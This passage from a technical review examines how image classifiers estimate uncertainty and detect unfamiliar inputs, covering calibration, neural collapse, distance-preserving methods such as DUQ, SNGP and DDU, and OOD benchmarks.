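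*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

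Corrupting images tends to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which worsens calibration if the network was overconfident on clean images but improves it if the network was underconfident. Correcting underconfidence on clean images then makes calibration worse on corrupted ones. For EVA, a newer network, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption.

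The newer networks are not shallow, so depth does not always lead to overconfidence. The six networks also differ in design, pretraining and regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as the penalty on large weights), and Hekler and colleagues could not isolate the cause. Stronger regularisation is a plausible cause, given the 2017 result on the weight penalty. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues, which concluded that overconfidence does not come solely from having too many parameters.

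### Softmax confidence on unfamiliar images

The calibration experiments used only images from classes the networks were trained on. Pearce and colleagues found that extra layers helped when the images came from other classes.

The experiments used VGG-style networks, which stack blocks of convolutional layers, each block ending in a pooling step that halves the image's height and width. MNIST served as the training data and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images, with the roles then reversed. As blocks were added, accuracy soon stopped improving but the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images kept rising, so better classification is unlikely to explain that rise.

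#### The filtering explanation

Pearce and colleagues think of a deep network as removing everything except the features that distinguish its classes. A convolutional filter gives its strongest output where a patch of the input matches the filter's weights. In early layers, filters match simple patterns, such as edges, which occur in almost any picture. Later layers combine these into patterns specific to the training classes, such as the loop of a 6.

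A shoe has edges but few loops like those in digits, so the late filters respond weakly and the final activation vector is short. The filters that do respond rarely do so in a combination that digits produce, so the vector also points in an unusual direction. Each added layer draws on a larger part of the image, which lets its filters match more complete shapes. Pearce and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar images would be less likely to contain these shapes, and they designed the VGG experiment to test this.

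They summarise the effect on softmax confidence in a simplified formula. With weight vectors of length 1, it is

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right)},$$

where θ is the angle between the activation and the nearest weight vector. For ten classes, it gives these values:

| Activation | Length | cos θ | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
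| Strong and familiar | 10 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Weak | 5 | 1 | 96.6% |
| Oddly combined | 10 | 0.5 | 98.0% |
| Weak and oddly combined | 5 | 0.5 | 70.2% |

Either change alone leaves confidence above 96%, but together they lower it to about 70%. The formula assumes the ideal arrangement of classes, in which an activation's cosines with all the weight vectors add up to zero. It also gives every other class a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1), so the total is zero only when cos θ is 1. If the other nine cosines are corrected to make the total zero, the confidence in the last row is at most 64%.

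#### Tests of the explanation

In the ResNet-18 networks that Pearce and colleagues trained, activations for unfamiliar images tended to be shorter and less closely aligned with any weight vector, which fits this account.

Pearce and colleagues found digit-like features in the random patterns, out of 100 million, that the network classified most confidently, which also supports the idea of a filter. But the network had only three convolutional layers and they did not repeat the test at other depths, so the result does not support the claim that depth strengthens the filter.

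The evidence on depth therefore rests on the VGG experiment, which varied other features of the network along with depth. In the version with eight convolutional layers, the first block has 32 filters per layer, the second has 64 and the last two have 128. Each block also adds a pooling step and batch normalisation.

Pooling in four blocks shrinks a 28 × 28 image to a single position, so the 512-unit layer that follows needs only about 66,000 weights. After a single block, the same layer would need 3.2 million, and the shallow network would have several times as many weights in total as the deep one. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to network size, but the pooling could have caused it instead of the added layers.

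Filtering can also remove evidence that an input is unfamiliar, if that evidence does not help separate the network's classes. This may be why the network trained on clothing placed handwritten digits among the ankle boots. Filtering can lower softmax confidence for many unfamiliar inputs while causing feature overlap for others.

### Overconfident but better at detection

The calibration results and the VGG results can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a shallow network and a deeper one both classify 97% of familiar inputs correctly in a two-class task. The shallow network's typical logit gap is 4 for familiar inputs and 3 for unfamiliar inputs, while the deeper network's typical gaps are 8 and 3.

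| Network | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | Overconfidence on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 98.2% | 95.3% | 1.2 points |
| Deeper | 99.97% | 95.3% | 3.0 points |

The deeper network is more overconfident, but it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better because its confidence increases only on the familiar ones. If the gap for unfamiliar inputs had also doubled, calibration would have worsened without any gain in detection. Pearce and colleagues state that their results do not cover calibration.

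The experiments also used tasks of very different difficulty. The 110-layer ResNet still misclassified about a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images, while digits and clothing are easy enough to classify that accuracy levelled off after a few blocks. Neither group measured both calibration and detection on the same series of increasingly deep networks.

### Distance in stacked layers

The VGG experiment did not include a comparison with distance scores. Adding layers can make distance fail as a measure of familiarity, even in a network that calculates little else. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an unusual type of network, built from bell-shaped functions that fade far from the training data. Because of this fading, a single-layer network can reject distant inputs.

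When they stacked several such layers and trained the network on four crescent-shaped classes, this ability disappeared:

1. The network placed bumps near three of the classes and none near the fourth.
2. Members of the fourth class therefore produced outputs near zero, layer after layer.
3. Towards the end, the network placed a bump at zero, which correctly identified the fourth class.
4. Inputs far from all the training data also produced zeros, so the network assigned them to the fourth class with high confidence.

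The network was accurate on its training classes, but a small distance in its last layer no longer meant that the input was near any training example. Khanna and colleagues corrected this by passing a number from layer to layer that records whether the bumps in earlier layers responded. If they did not, the number suppresses all later responses. Training then produced some extremely wide bumps that responded to almost anything, so Khanna and colleagues also had to penalise width.

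Ordinary classifiers do not use bumps, so the example shows only what can happen. The underlying problem is still feature overlap. The training loss does not penalize a network for mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same region of activation space as a known class.

### Scores from earlier and later layers

Activations can be taken from any layer of a trained network. A layer can give two different inputs the same activation, and no later layer can then separate them. Early activations therefore keep differences between inputs that later ones may lose, including many that do not matter for the task.

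In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) compared density scores from different layers. They reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and fitted five Gaussians per class. Then they rotated images of handwritten digits in steps of 20°, added increasing noise to images of house numbers, and measured how quickly each layer's density separated the altered images from the originals.

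Density in early layers flagged the altered images sooner. Density in late layers reacted more slowly and behaved more like ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but needed less computation than either. The better choice depends on the purpose. If a digit rotated by 20° still gets the right label, flagging it doesn't help predict mistakes, but it can show that the camera has tilted.

No layer was consistently best on unfamiliar images. The table gives some of the AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks, with an ensemble of ten networks for comparison. Layer 34 has only ten numbers, one per class, so it evidently consists of the logits.

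| Training data | Images to detect | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | House numbers turned by 90° | 62% | 65% | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | 79% | 87% | 82% | 65% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 4% | 3% | 9% | 74% | 72% |

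Early layers easily detected noise, which differs from a photograph in every small patch. They did poorly on house numbers turned on their side, because early filters respond to small local patterns, and a rotated photograph contains mostly the same patterns. Only the late layers combine these patterns into whole digits.

The 4% in the last row is much worse than guessing. In 96 of 100 random pairs, the first layer's density was higher for the house number than for the CIFAR-10 image, making the house number appear more familiar. Postels and colleagues connect this to a known failure of generative models, which estimate the density of the images themselves. A likely reason is that house numbers are smooth, so their simple features fall in the middle of the range that CIFAR-10 covers. In the opposite direction, CIFAR-10's varied textures fall well outside the range of house numbers, which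 would explain the 99% in the first row.

The STL-10 result is harder to interpret because nine of the dataset's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so most of its images belong to classes the network has learned. The lower AUROC in the logits may therefore be partly appropriate, and the early layers may be reacting to differences in how the images were collected and resized.

Late layers worked better for ambiguous inputs. Postels and colleagues converted each layer's fitted densities into class probabilities and computed the entropy of those probabilities. In late layers, this entropy predicted mistakes about as well as softmax entropy, but it did poorly in the early layers of the house-number network. They attribute the poor result to the difficulty of fitting a density to so many activations. Early layers also separate the classes less well.

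#### Combining layers in pretrained networks

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found a different result in large pretrained networks. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, they computed a softmax score at each layer of several image models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with text. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the final layer was usually the best single choice. An intermediate layer occasionally did better, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

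This does not contradict the 2020 results, because the two studies used different scores. Postels and colleagues fitted a new density to every layer, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues fed every layer's activation into the classifier, which normally receives only the last layer's. The classifier was never trained on early activations, which puts them at a disadvantage. An early layer could therefore score poorly because the information is missing or only because the classifier cannot use it.

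Averaging the scores of several layers helped, particularly in CLIP. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers using only familiar images. They calculated the average score for many combinations of layers and picked the combination whose scores were most concentrated. They always included the last layer, and combinations of three to six layers worked best.

| CLIP model | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, combined layers |
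|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

These figures are averages over four sets of unfamiliar images, and the results differed widely between sets. With ViT-B/16, combining layers cut FPR95 on pictures of textures from 57% to 26%, but raised it on SUN, a collection of scenes, from 37% to 46%. The best combination of layers also depended on the familiar data. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and another dataset, Pascal-VOC.

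ViT-L/14, which has twice as many layers as the other two models, gained almost nothing from averaging its layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues think this is because its layers are more redundant. ViT-L/14 is also wider than the other two, so this comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of width.

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) removed the early layers' disadvantage by training a new output layer on each intermediate activation while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then tested each layer's accuracy on altered data. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points on digits with misleading colours and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. The results show that the last layer of a ResNet can lack useful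 information that an earlier one has, though the experiment measured correct classification rather than the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### Neural collapse

One reason the last layer loses information is neural collapse, the tendency of each class's activations to shrink towards a single point late in training. It follows from the same pressure that makes networks overconfident:

1. The network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, but the loss is still above zero, so training goes on widening the logit gaps.
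2. An example's logit gaps widen as its activation moves towards its own class's weight vector and away from the others. Differences between two examples of the same class do not help with this, so both move towards the same best position.
3. Classes that lie close together add the most to the loss, so training pushes them apart until all the class points are about equally far from one another.
4. Each weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class's point.

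The end state is the ideal arrangement that Pearce and colleagues derived, but real networks may not reach it. In the networks they plotted, the classes formed well-separated clusters that had not shrunk to points. Uselis and Oh report that other researchers have also observed less severe collapse in intermediate layers.

#### How collapse affects distances

Suppose the activations of the 1s have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a shoe lands 2 units from their centroid. Its Mahalanobis distance is 2, so many genuine 1s lie as far out. Collapse then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. There are three possibilities for the shoe:

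| Where the shoe lands after collapse | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it was | 2 | 20 |
| It moves inwards in proportion to the 1s | 0.2 | 2 |
| It lands on the class point | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, collapse makes distance a much clearer measure of uncertainty, because the familiar activations have moved out of the region around the shoe. In the second, collapse has no effect, and in the third, it makes distance useless. Training determines only where the training examples go, and the loss is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to find out which one occurs by retraining networks to collapse more or less, or by comparing networks that already differ in how much they collapse.

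Collapse also leaves most of the activation space empty. Ten evenly spread class points span only nine directions, so in a ResNet-18, which has 512-dimensional activations, the training examples would hardly vary in the other 503. If an unfamiliar input's activation differs from theirs in one of those directions, a score that measures variation in that direction can easily detect it, even if the input's logits look normal.

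Mahalanobis distance can lose its advantage over Euclidean distance. If collapse reduces the variances to 0.0001, a stabilising constant of 0.01 outweighs them, and the Mahalanobis distance is about ten times the Euclidean distance in every direction. It then no longer reflects which directions normally vary.

Neural collapse aligns the class centroids with the weight vectors, so the difference between an input's squared distances to two centroids would also repeat what softmax measures, and only the distance itself could add information.

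Mistakes can also become harder to detect. A badly written 7 that the network takes for a 1 may land almost exactly on the point for the 1s. Its distance from that point is then close to zero and its softmax confidence close to 100%, so neither score indicates an error.

#### Collapse and added layers

Uselis and Oh also describe a "tunnel effect" that Masarczyk and colleagues reported in 2023. The first layers of a network produce activations that a linear classifier can already separate into classes. The later layers, called the tunnel, mostly compress these activations, which harms performance on data from other sources. If extra layers mainly lengthen the tunnel, distances in the last layer could become less informative as networks get deeper, while distances in earlier layers remain useful. This is a hypothesis, since the reported effect concerns classification rather than distance scores.

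### Depth apart from width, data and training time

Kaur and colleagues tested two ResNets on house numbers, but a single pair of networks cannot isolate the effect of depth. With 50 layers instead of 34, softmax rejected more of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance rejected fewer, as one would expect if filtering helps softmax and compression hurts distance. However, in the standard designs, the 50-layer network also uses a different kind of block, and its last activation has 2,048 numbers instead of 512, which makes the covariance matrix much harder to estimate.

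Guo and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of depth because they held width fixed, but they measured only calibration. None of these experiments compared softmax probability with distance on the same ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, across networks of several depths with the same width, data and training time.

Networks of different depths are hard to compare fairly because they fit their training data at different speeds. Both overconfidence and neural collapse develop mainly after a network has fitted its data, so with equal training time, a network that fits sooner would spend longer in that later phase. Stopping every network at the same training loss would avoid this, but the networks would then differ in training time.

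## Experiments that train a network to preserve distances

Training on class labels determines where familiar inputs land in activation space, but unfamiliar ones can land anywhere, including on a class centroid. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by constraining training so that different inputs get different activations.

### What a classifier can ignore

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that receives two measurements, each usually within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from occasional labelling errors. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the second measurement and can give the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same activation, even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

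The network should flag such a value if the second measurement is medical, but ignore it if the measurement is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them which differences matter.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint preserves all differences to some extent. Mukhoti and colleagues write it as

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

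where *d*ᵢ (*I* for input) is the distance between two inputs and *d*_F is the distance between their activations. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from moving the activation very far. The lower limit prevents feature overlap. With *K*_L = 0.1, for example, the activations of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) would have to be at least 100 units apart. The upper limit alone would not be enough, because a network that gives every input the same activation satisfies it.

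An ordinary image classifier's activations contain fewer numbers than its images, so some changes to an image leave the activation unchanged. The classifier therefore cannot meet the lower limit for every pair of inputs. The methods can only encourage the network to preserve distances between the kinds of images it is likely to receive.

#### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

A residual connection adds a block's input *h* to the block's output *g*(*h*), so differences in *h* can pass through even if *g* ignores them. Spectral normalisation limits how much *g* can stretch distances. It finds the largest factor by which each weight matrix can lengthen a vector and rescales the matrix to keep that factor below a chosen value. If *g* multiplies distances by at most *c*, and *c* is less than 1, then

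$$(1-c)\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert\le\lVert (h_1+g(h_1))-(h_2+g(h_2))\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert .$$

With *c* = 0.5, a block can shrink or grow a distance by at most half. Without the residual connection, only an upper limit on the distance remains, because a matrix that can't stretch vectors much can still shrink some of them to zero.

The guarantee weakens with each additional block. Distances could shrink to 1/256 of their original size or grow 26-fold across the eight residual blocks of a ResNet-18, and could shrink to about 1/65,000 or grow more than 600-fold across the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50. Real networks may stay far from these worst cases, but the calculation leaves out the steps that reduce an image's height and width, which can remove differences completely.

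### DUQ: learned centroids and a gradient penalty

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, replaces the softmax layer with distances to learned class centroids. For class *c*, with centroid *e*, it computes

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left[-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right].$$

Here *W* is a learned weight matrix for the class, *n* is the number of entries in the centroid and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. *K* is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far from it. The network predicts the class with the largest *K* and uses that value as its confidence. Unlike softmax probabilities, the *K* values don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be low at once.

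Training pushes *K* towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. Each centroid follows a running average of its class's activations. To keep the network sensitive to its input, the training loss also includes a gradient penalty,

$$\lambda\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\rVert^2-1\Big]^2 .$$

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the *K* values changes as the input changes. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large. It also works against collapse, because *K* peaks at a centroid, where its gradient is zero. A training example exactly on its centroid therefore incurs nearly the full penalty λ if the other centroids are far away.

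On the two half-moon classes, a network without the penalty and one whose penalty applied only to large gradients both remained certain in some areas far from the training data. A network with the two-sided penalty was certain only near the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction for each input. A network could still be insensitive to changes at right angles to that direction.

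They trained on clothing and then on CIFAR-10, with handwritten digits and house numbers as the respective unfamiliar images. The AUROCs were:

| Method | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |

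On clothing, nearly all of DUQ's advantage over softmax came from the distance-based output, and larger values of λ lowered the AUROC to as low as 93.2%. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than softmax, and the penalty raised its AUROC by 6.6 points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, which makes the network more likely to collapse them onto one centroid.

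The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made DUQ about as slow to train as the ensemble of five, although the trained DUQ made predictions about four times faster.

### When ambiguity looks like distance

Mukhoti and colleagues criticise DUQ for confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Because *K* falls exponentially with squared distance from a centroid, an activation between two centroids can look as unfamiliar as one far from every class.

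The five-point example shows the problem, with *K* simplified to exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance to the centroid. The table compares the typical P and the ambiguous Q with a new unfamiliar input, U, at (4, 0, 2.83). Like Q, U is 2.83 units from class A's centroid, but much farther from class B's.

| Point | Largest *K* | Log density | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, typical | 1 | −2.8 | 0.09 |
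| Q, ambiguous | 0.018 | −6.1 | 0.69 |
| U, unfamiliar | 0.018 | −18.8 | 0.09 |

DUQ gives Q and U the same confidence. Different weight matrices would change which points tie, but ties would still occur.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues reply that DUQ can represent ambiguity by placing the centroids of overlapping classes close together. In their test on two overlapping clusters of points, uncertainty did rise where the clusters met. But this helps only partly. If half the training labels for an in-between digit are 1 and half are 7, DUQ's loss is lowest when *K* is 0.5 for both classes. Even a perfectly trained network would then give that digit the same score as an unfamiliar input whose largest *K* is 0.5. The second-largest *K* might distinguish the two inputs, but DUQ does not use it, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two kinds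 of uncertainty.

#### SNGP: a Gaussian-process output

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses spectral normalisation and replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process. This layer predicts a logit and a variance, which is small near the training activations and rises to a fixed maximum far from them. An exact Gaussian process would compare each input with every training example. SNGP approximates it with a fixed set of random features, so the computation per prediction does not grow with the training set.

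The variance would be a useful measure of unfamiliarity, but SNGP combines it with the logits to produce class probabilities. A common approximation for two classes divides the logit gap by √(1 + π*v*/8), where *v* is the variance of the gap. This gives a probability of 73% both for an unfamiliar input with a gap of 4 and a variance of 40, and for a familiar, ambiguous input with a gap of 1 and no variance. Mukhoti and colleagues note that drawing random samples from the Gaussian process could in theory separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but this would require modelling how the logits of different classes vary together, which SNGP does not do.

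#### DDU: density for one uncertainty, entropy for the other

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), uses the same constraint as SNGP but keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits the Gaussian mixture described earlier, with one Gaussian per class. Low density indicates that an input is unfamiliar, which singles out U in the table above. If an input is familiar, softmax entropy shows whether it is ambiguous, which singles out Q.

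This is the method behind the 99.9% AUROC on Dirty-MNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared it with the alternatives on ordinary photographs, using a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with wide layers. They repeated the experiment 25 times and report these average AUROCs, where Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet |
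|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

DDU was the best single network in every column and roughly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10. SNGP did better than softmax in three columns and worse in two. DUQ did worse than softmax in all three of its tests, although it had done better on house numbers in 2020. The softmax baseline scored 94.4% this time, up from 90.6%, perhaps because the network was larger.

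Since SNGP and DDU share the constraint, Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that SNGP's more complicated output layer is unnecessary. But DDU differs from the softmax baseline in both the constraint and the score, so the table does not show which produced the improvement.

### Does the constraint help?

Density in activation space can measure uncertainty better than softmax entropy even when the network isn't trained to preserve distances, as it did on all five of Pearce and colleagues' datasets. To isolate the effect of the distance-preserving constraint, researchers need to vary the constraint while computing the uncertainty score the same way, as van Amersfoort and colleagues did with DUQ on CIFAR-10.

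In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied how strongly several methods constrain a network to preserve distances. They trained digit classifiers, rotated the test digits by up to 180° and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. They call this calibration, although it is a measure of ranking. If preserving distances helps, a stronger constraint should improve the separation.

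| Method | How it keeps information about the input | Correlation between strength and ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 |
| MIR | Reconstructing the input from its activation | 0.76 |

MIR, a method from the group's earlier work, was the only one with a clear positive relationship. Further tests on images of clothing and on detecting unfamiliar images gave similar results. Postels and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of distance the constraint preserves, because distances between pixel values mean little for images.

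For example, a 1 can be drawn as a single column of 20 white pixels. Shifting the column one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, so the new image is √40, or about 6.3 units, from the original. Adding a bar of six pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, but this image is only √6, or about 2.4 units, from the original. A network that preserves pixel distances would therefore place the shifted 1 farther from the original than the 7 is.

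However, the experiment was a weak test of distance preservation. The network had three fully connected layers, and the description does not mention residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation does not limit how much a layer can shrink distances. The best setting for DDU also allowed each layer to stretch distances up to sixfold, while the guarantee for residual networks requires a limit below 1.

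Postels and colleagues may also have put the constraint at a disadvantage by how they chose its strength for their main comparisons. They picked the setting with the lowest loss on held-out familiar data, which for DUQ on digits was a penalty of zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had warned that accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because greater sensitivity to the input can make classification slightly worse.

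#### Results that did not carry over

With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was only 66.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five runs. SNGP reached 92.5% and an ensemble 93.7%. Mukhoti and colleagues report 97.9% for DDU, but they used a different network and slightly changed the standard residual design to make it more sensitive. A ResNet-50's long activation vectors also make the class covariances hard to estimate. Any of these differences could have contributed to the lower score.

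Results for unconstrained networks vary about as widely. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a plain Mahalanobis score on an ordinary ResNet-18 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 60.7%, while Pearce and colleagues' density scores for CIFAR-10 averaged 89.3% across four sets of unfamiliar images. The details of the network and the fitted density evidently matter at least as much as whether training included a constraint.

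Postels and colleagues also tested how well the methods predict mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 67.3% for DDU's density, 78.2% for softmax entropy, 83.3% for SNGP and 85.0% for an ensemble. In a simulated driving task with fading light and increasing rain, DDU's density scored 46.7%, which is worse than guessing, while SNGP scored 85.3% and softmax entropy 85.4%.

This comparison uses density alone to judge whether an answer is correct, whereas DDU also uses softmax entropy, because a network can misclassify an ambiguous input in a dense region. The result still shows that density alone can be a poor guide to correctness. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predictions, which may explain why it did better.

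### Experiments that control collapse

Neural collapse works against distance preservation because it maps different images of a class to nearly the same point. If preserving distances helps detection, strengthening collapse should hurt detection. Two experiments that strengthened collapse led to opposite conclusions.

| | *Don't Collapse Your Features* | Harun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100, 100 classes of larger photographs |
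| Method of strengthening collapse | A loss that pulls activations towards their class centre | Fixed output-side layers and length normalisation |
| Activations used | A middle stage and the last stage together | Extra layers after the main network |
| Score | Mahalanobis distance, combined with other evidence | Energy score, calculated from logits |
| Reported effect on detection | Slightly worse | Better |

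#### Pulling classes together with CenterLoss

*Don't Collapse Your Features*, from May 2026, tests CenterLoss, which adds a penalty for the distance between each training activation and its class centre. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them apparently rose from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%. But the AUROC for detecting house numbers, CIFAR-100 images and random noise fell in all three cases, and the average dropped from 94.8% to 93.7%.

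The paper suggests two reasons. The first is that tighter clusters might leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs, but this is hard to reconcile with the higher ratio, which means the classes were farther apart relative to their spread. The second, which is more plausible, is that the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance becomes difficult to estimate and invert reliably when familiar activations hardly vary in most directions.

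The 1.2-point drop in AUROC is weak evidence of harm, because the comparison used one random starting point and the paper did not repeat the version without CenterLoss. Five runs with CenterLoss gave average AUROCs from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the drop is not much larger than the variation between runs.

Combining layers had an effect of about the same size. With CenterLoss, using only the last stage lowered the average AUROC from 93.7% to 92.7%. Including the middle stage raised AUROC on house numbers from 89.9% to 91.6% and also helped with noise. It made no useful difference on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 in texture and differ mainly in what they show. These results fit the earlier finding that early layers respond to local patterns, but they also come from one run.

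#### Strengthening collapse in the last layers

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, divide a network into an encoder and a two-layer projector. They try to prevent neural collapse in the encoder and encourage it in the projector. In the encoder, an extra loss pushes each activation away from its nearest neighbour in the same batch of training images. They fix the projector's weights in the evenly spread arrangement that neural collapse tends to produce, and give its output a fixed length.

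They measured detection by FPR95, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images. In the VGG17 network, FPR95 was 65.1% in the projector and 87.6% in the less collapsed encoder. Detection also improved with collapse across the layers of the network, with a correlation of 0.77. Layers differ in much more than collapse, though, so retrained networks give better evidence:

| VGG17 network | Spread within classes (NC1, lower means more collapse) | FPR95 |
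|---|---|---|
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Fixed projector without length normalisation | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Fixed projector with length normalisation | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| The same, with one layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| The same, but twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.7% |

Tighter classes alone cannot explain the detection results. Fixing the projector's weights and normalising its output each increased collapse and improved detection, but other comparisons did not follow this pattern. The single-layer projector was slightly more collapsed than the two-layer one and much worse at detection, and the wider projector was the most collapsed but not the best at detection. The trainable projector had less spread than the fixed one without normalisation, yet detected less well. In a small vision transformer, the full method reduced FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% while making the final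 activations slightly less collapsed.

The baselines were also unusually weak. Ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 networks had FPR95s of 94.9% and 97.4%, compared with 95% for a random score. This may be partly due to the energy score. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so the usual training loss does not control the energy's overall level. Fixing the length of the projector's output limits how far the logits can vary, which could improve the energy score whether or not the classes collapse.

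#### Whether the two results conflict

Both results can be true, since collapse can make the covariance harder to estimate without harming a score based on logits. The training methods also differ. CenterLoss only pulls each class's activations together, while Harun and colleagues' projector imposes a particular arrangement on its weights. Neither study compared energy with Mahalanobis distance on the same networks as collapse increased, so the scores, the training methods or the data could explain the conflict.

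Harun and colleagues' results suggest that a network may be able to preserve distances in some layers and collapse classes in others. They added a loss that keeps activations apart in the encoder, and FPR95 in the collapsed projector fell from 67.5% to 65.1%. The encoder's activations were also more useful than the projector's for learning new classes, with an average error of 41.9% compared with 66.4%. A network may therefore do best if it keeps differences between inputs through most of its layers and compresses each class only near the output, although a gain of 2.4 points in one architecture is modest support for that design.

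## Benchmarks on detecting unfamiliar inputs

DDU detected images of house numbers much better in one group's experiments than in another's, and the two groups used different networks. Benchmarks reduce such differences by testing every score on the same trained networks and the same images.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark includes a trained classifier, its training images and several collections of unfamiliar images. Researchers use the training images to calculate any quantities required for a score, such as class centroids. They then score the familiar test images and each unfamiliar collection, and report AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the collections.

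OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers, divides its datasets of unfamiliar images into near and far. Near images show classes missing from the training data but look much like the training images, while far images also look different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the small photographs in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far. This division is based on the images rather than their activations, so a far image's activation can still be close to a class centroid.

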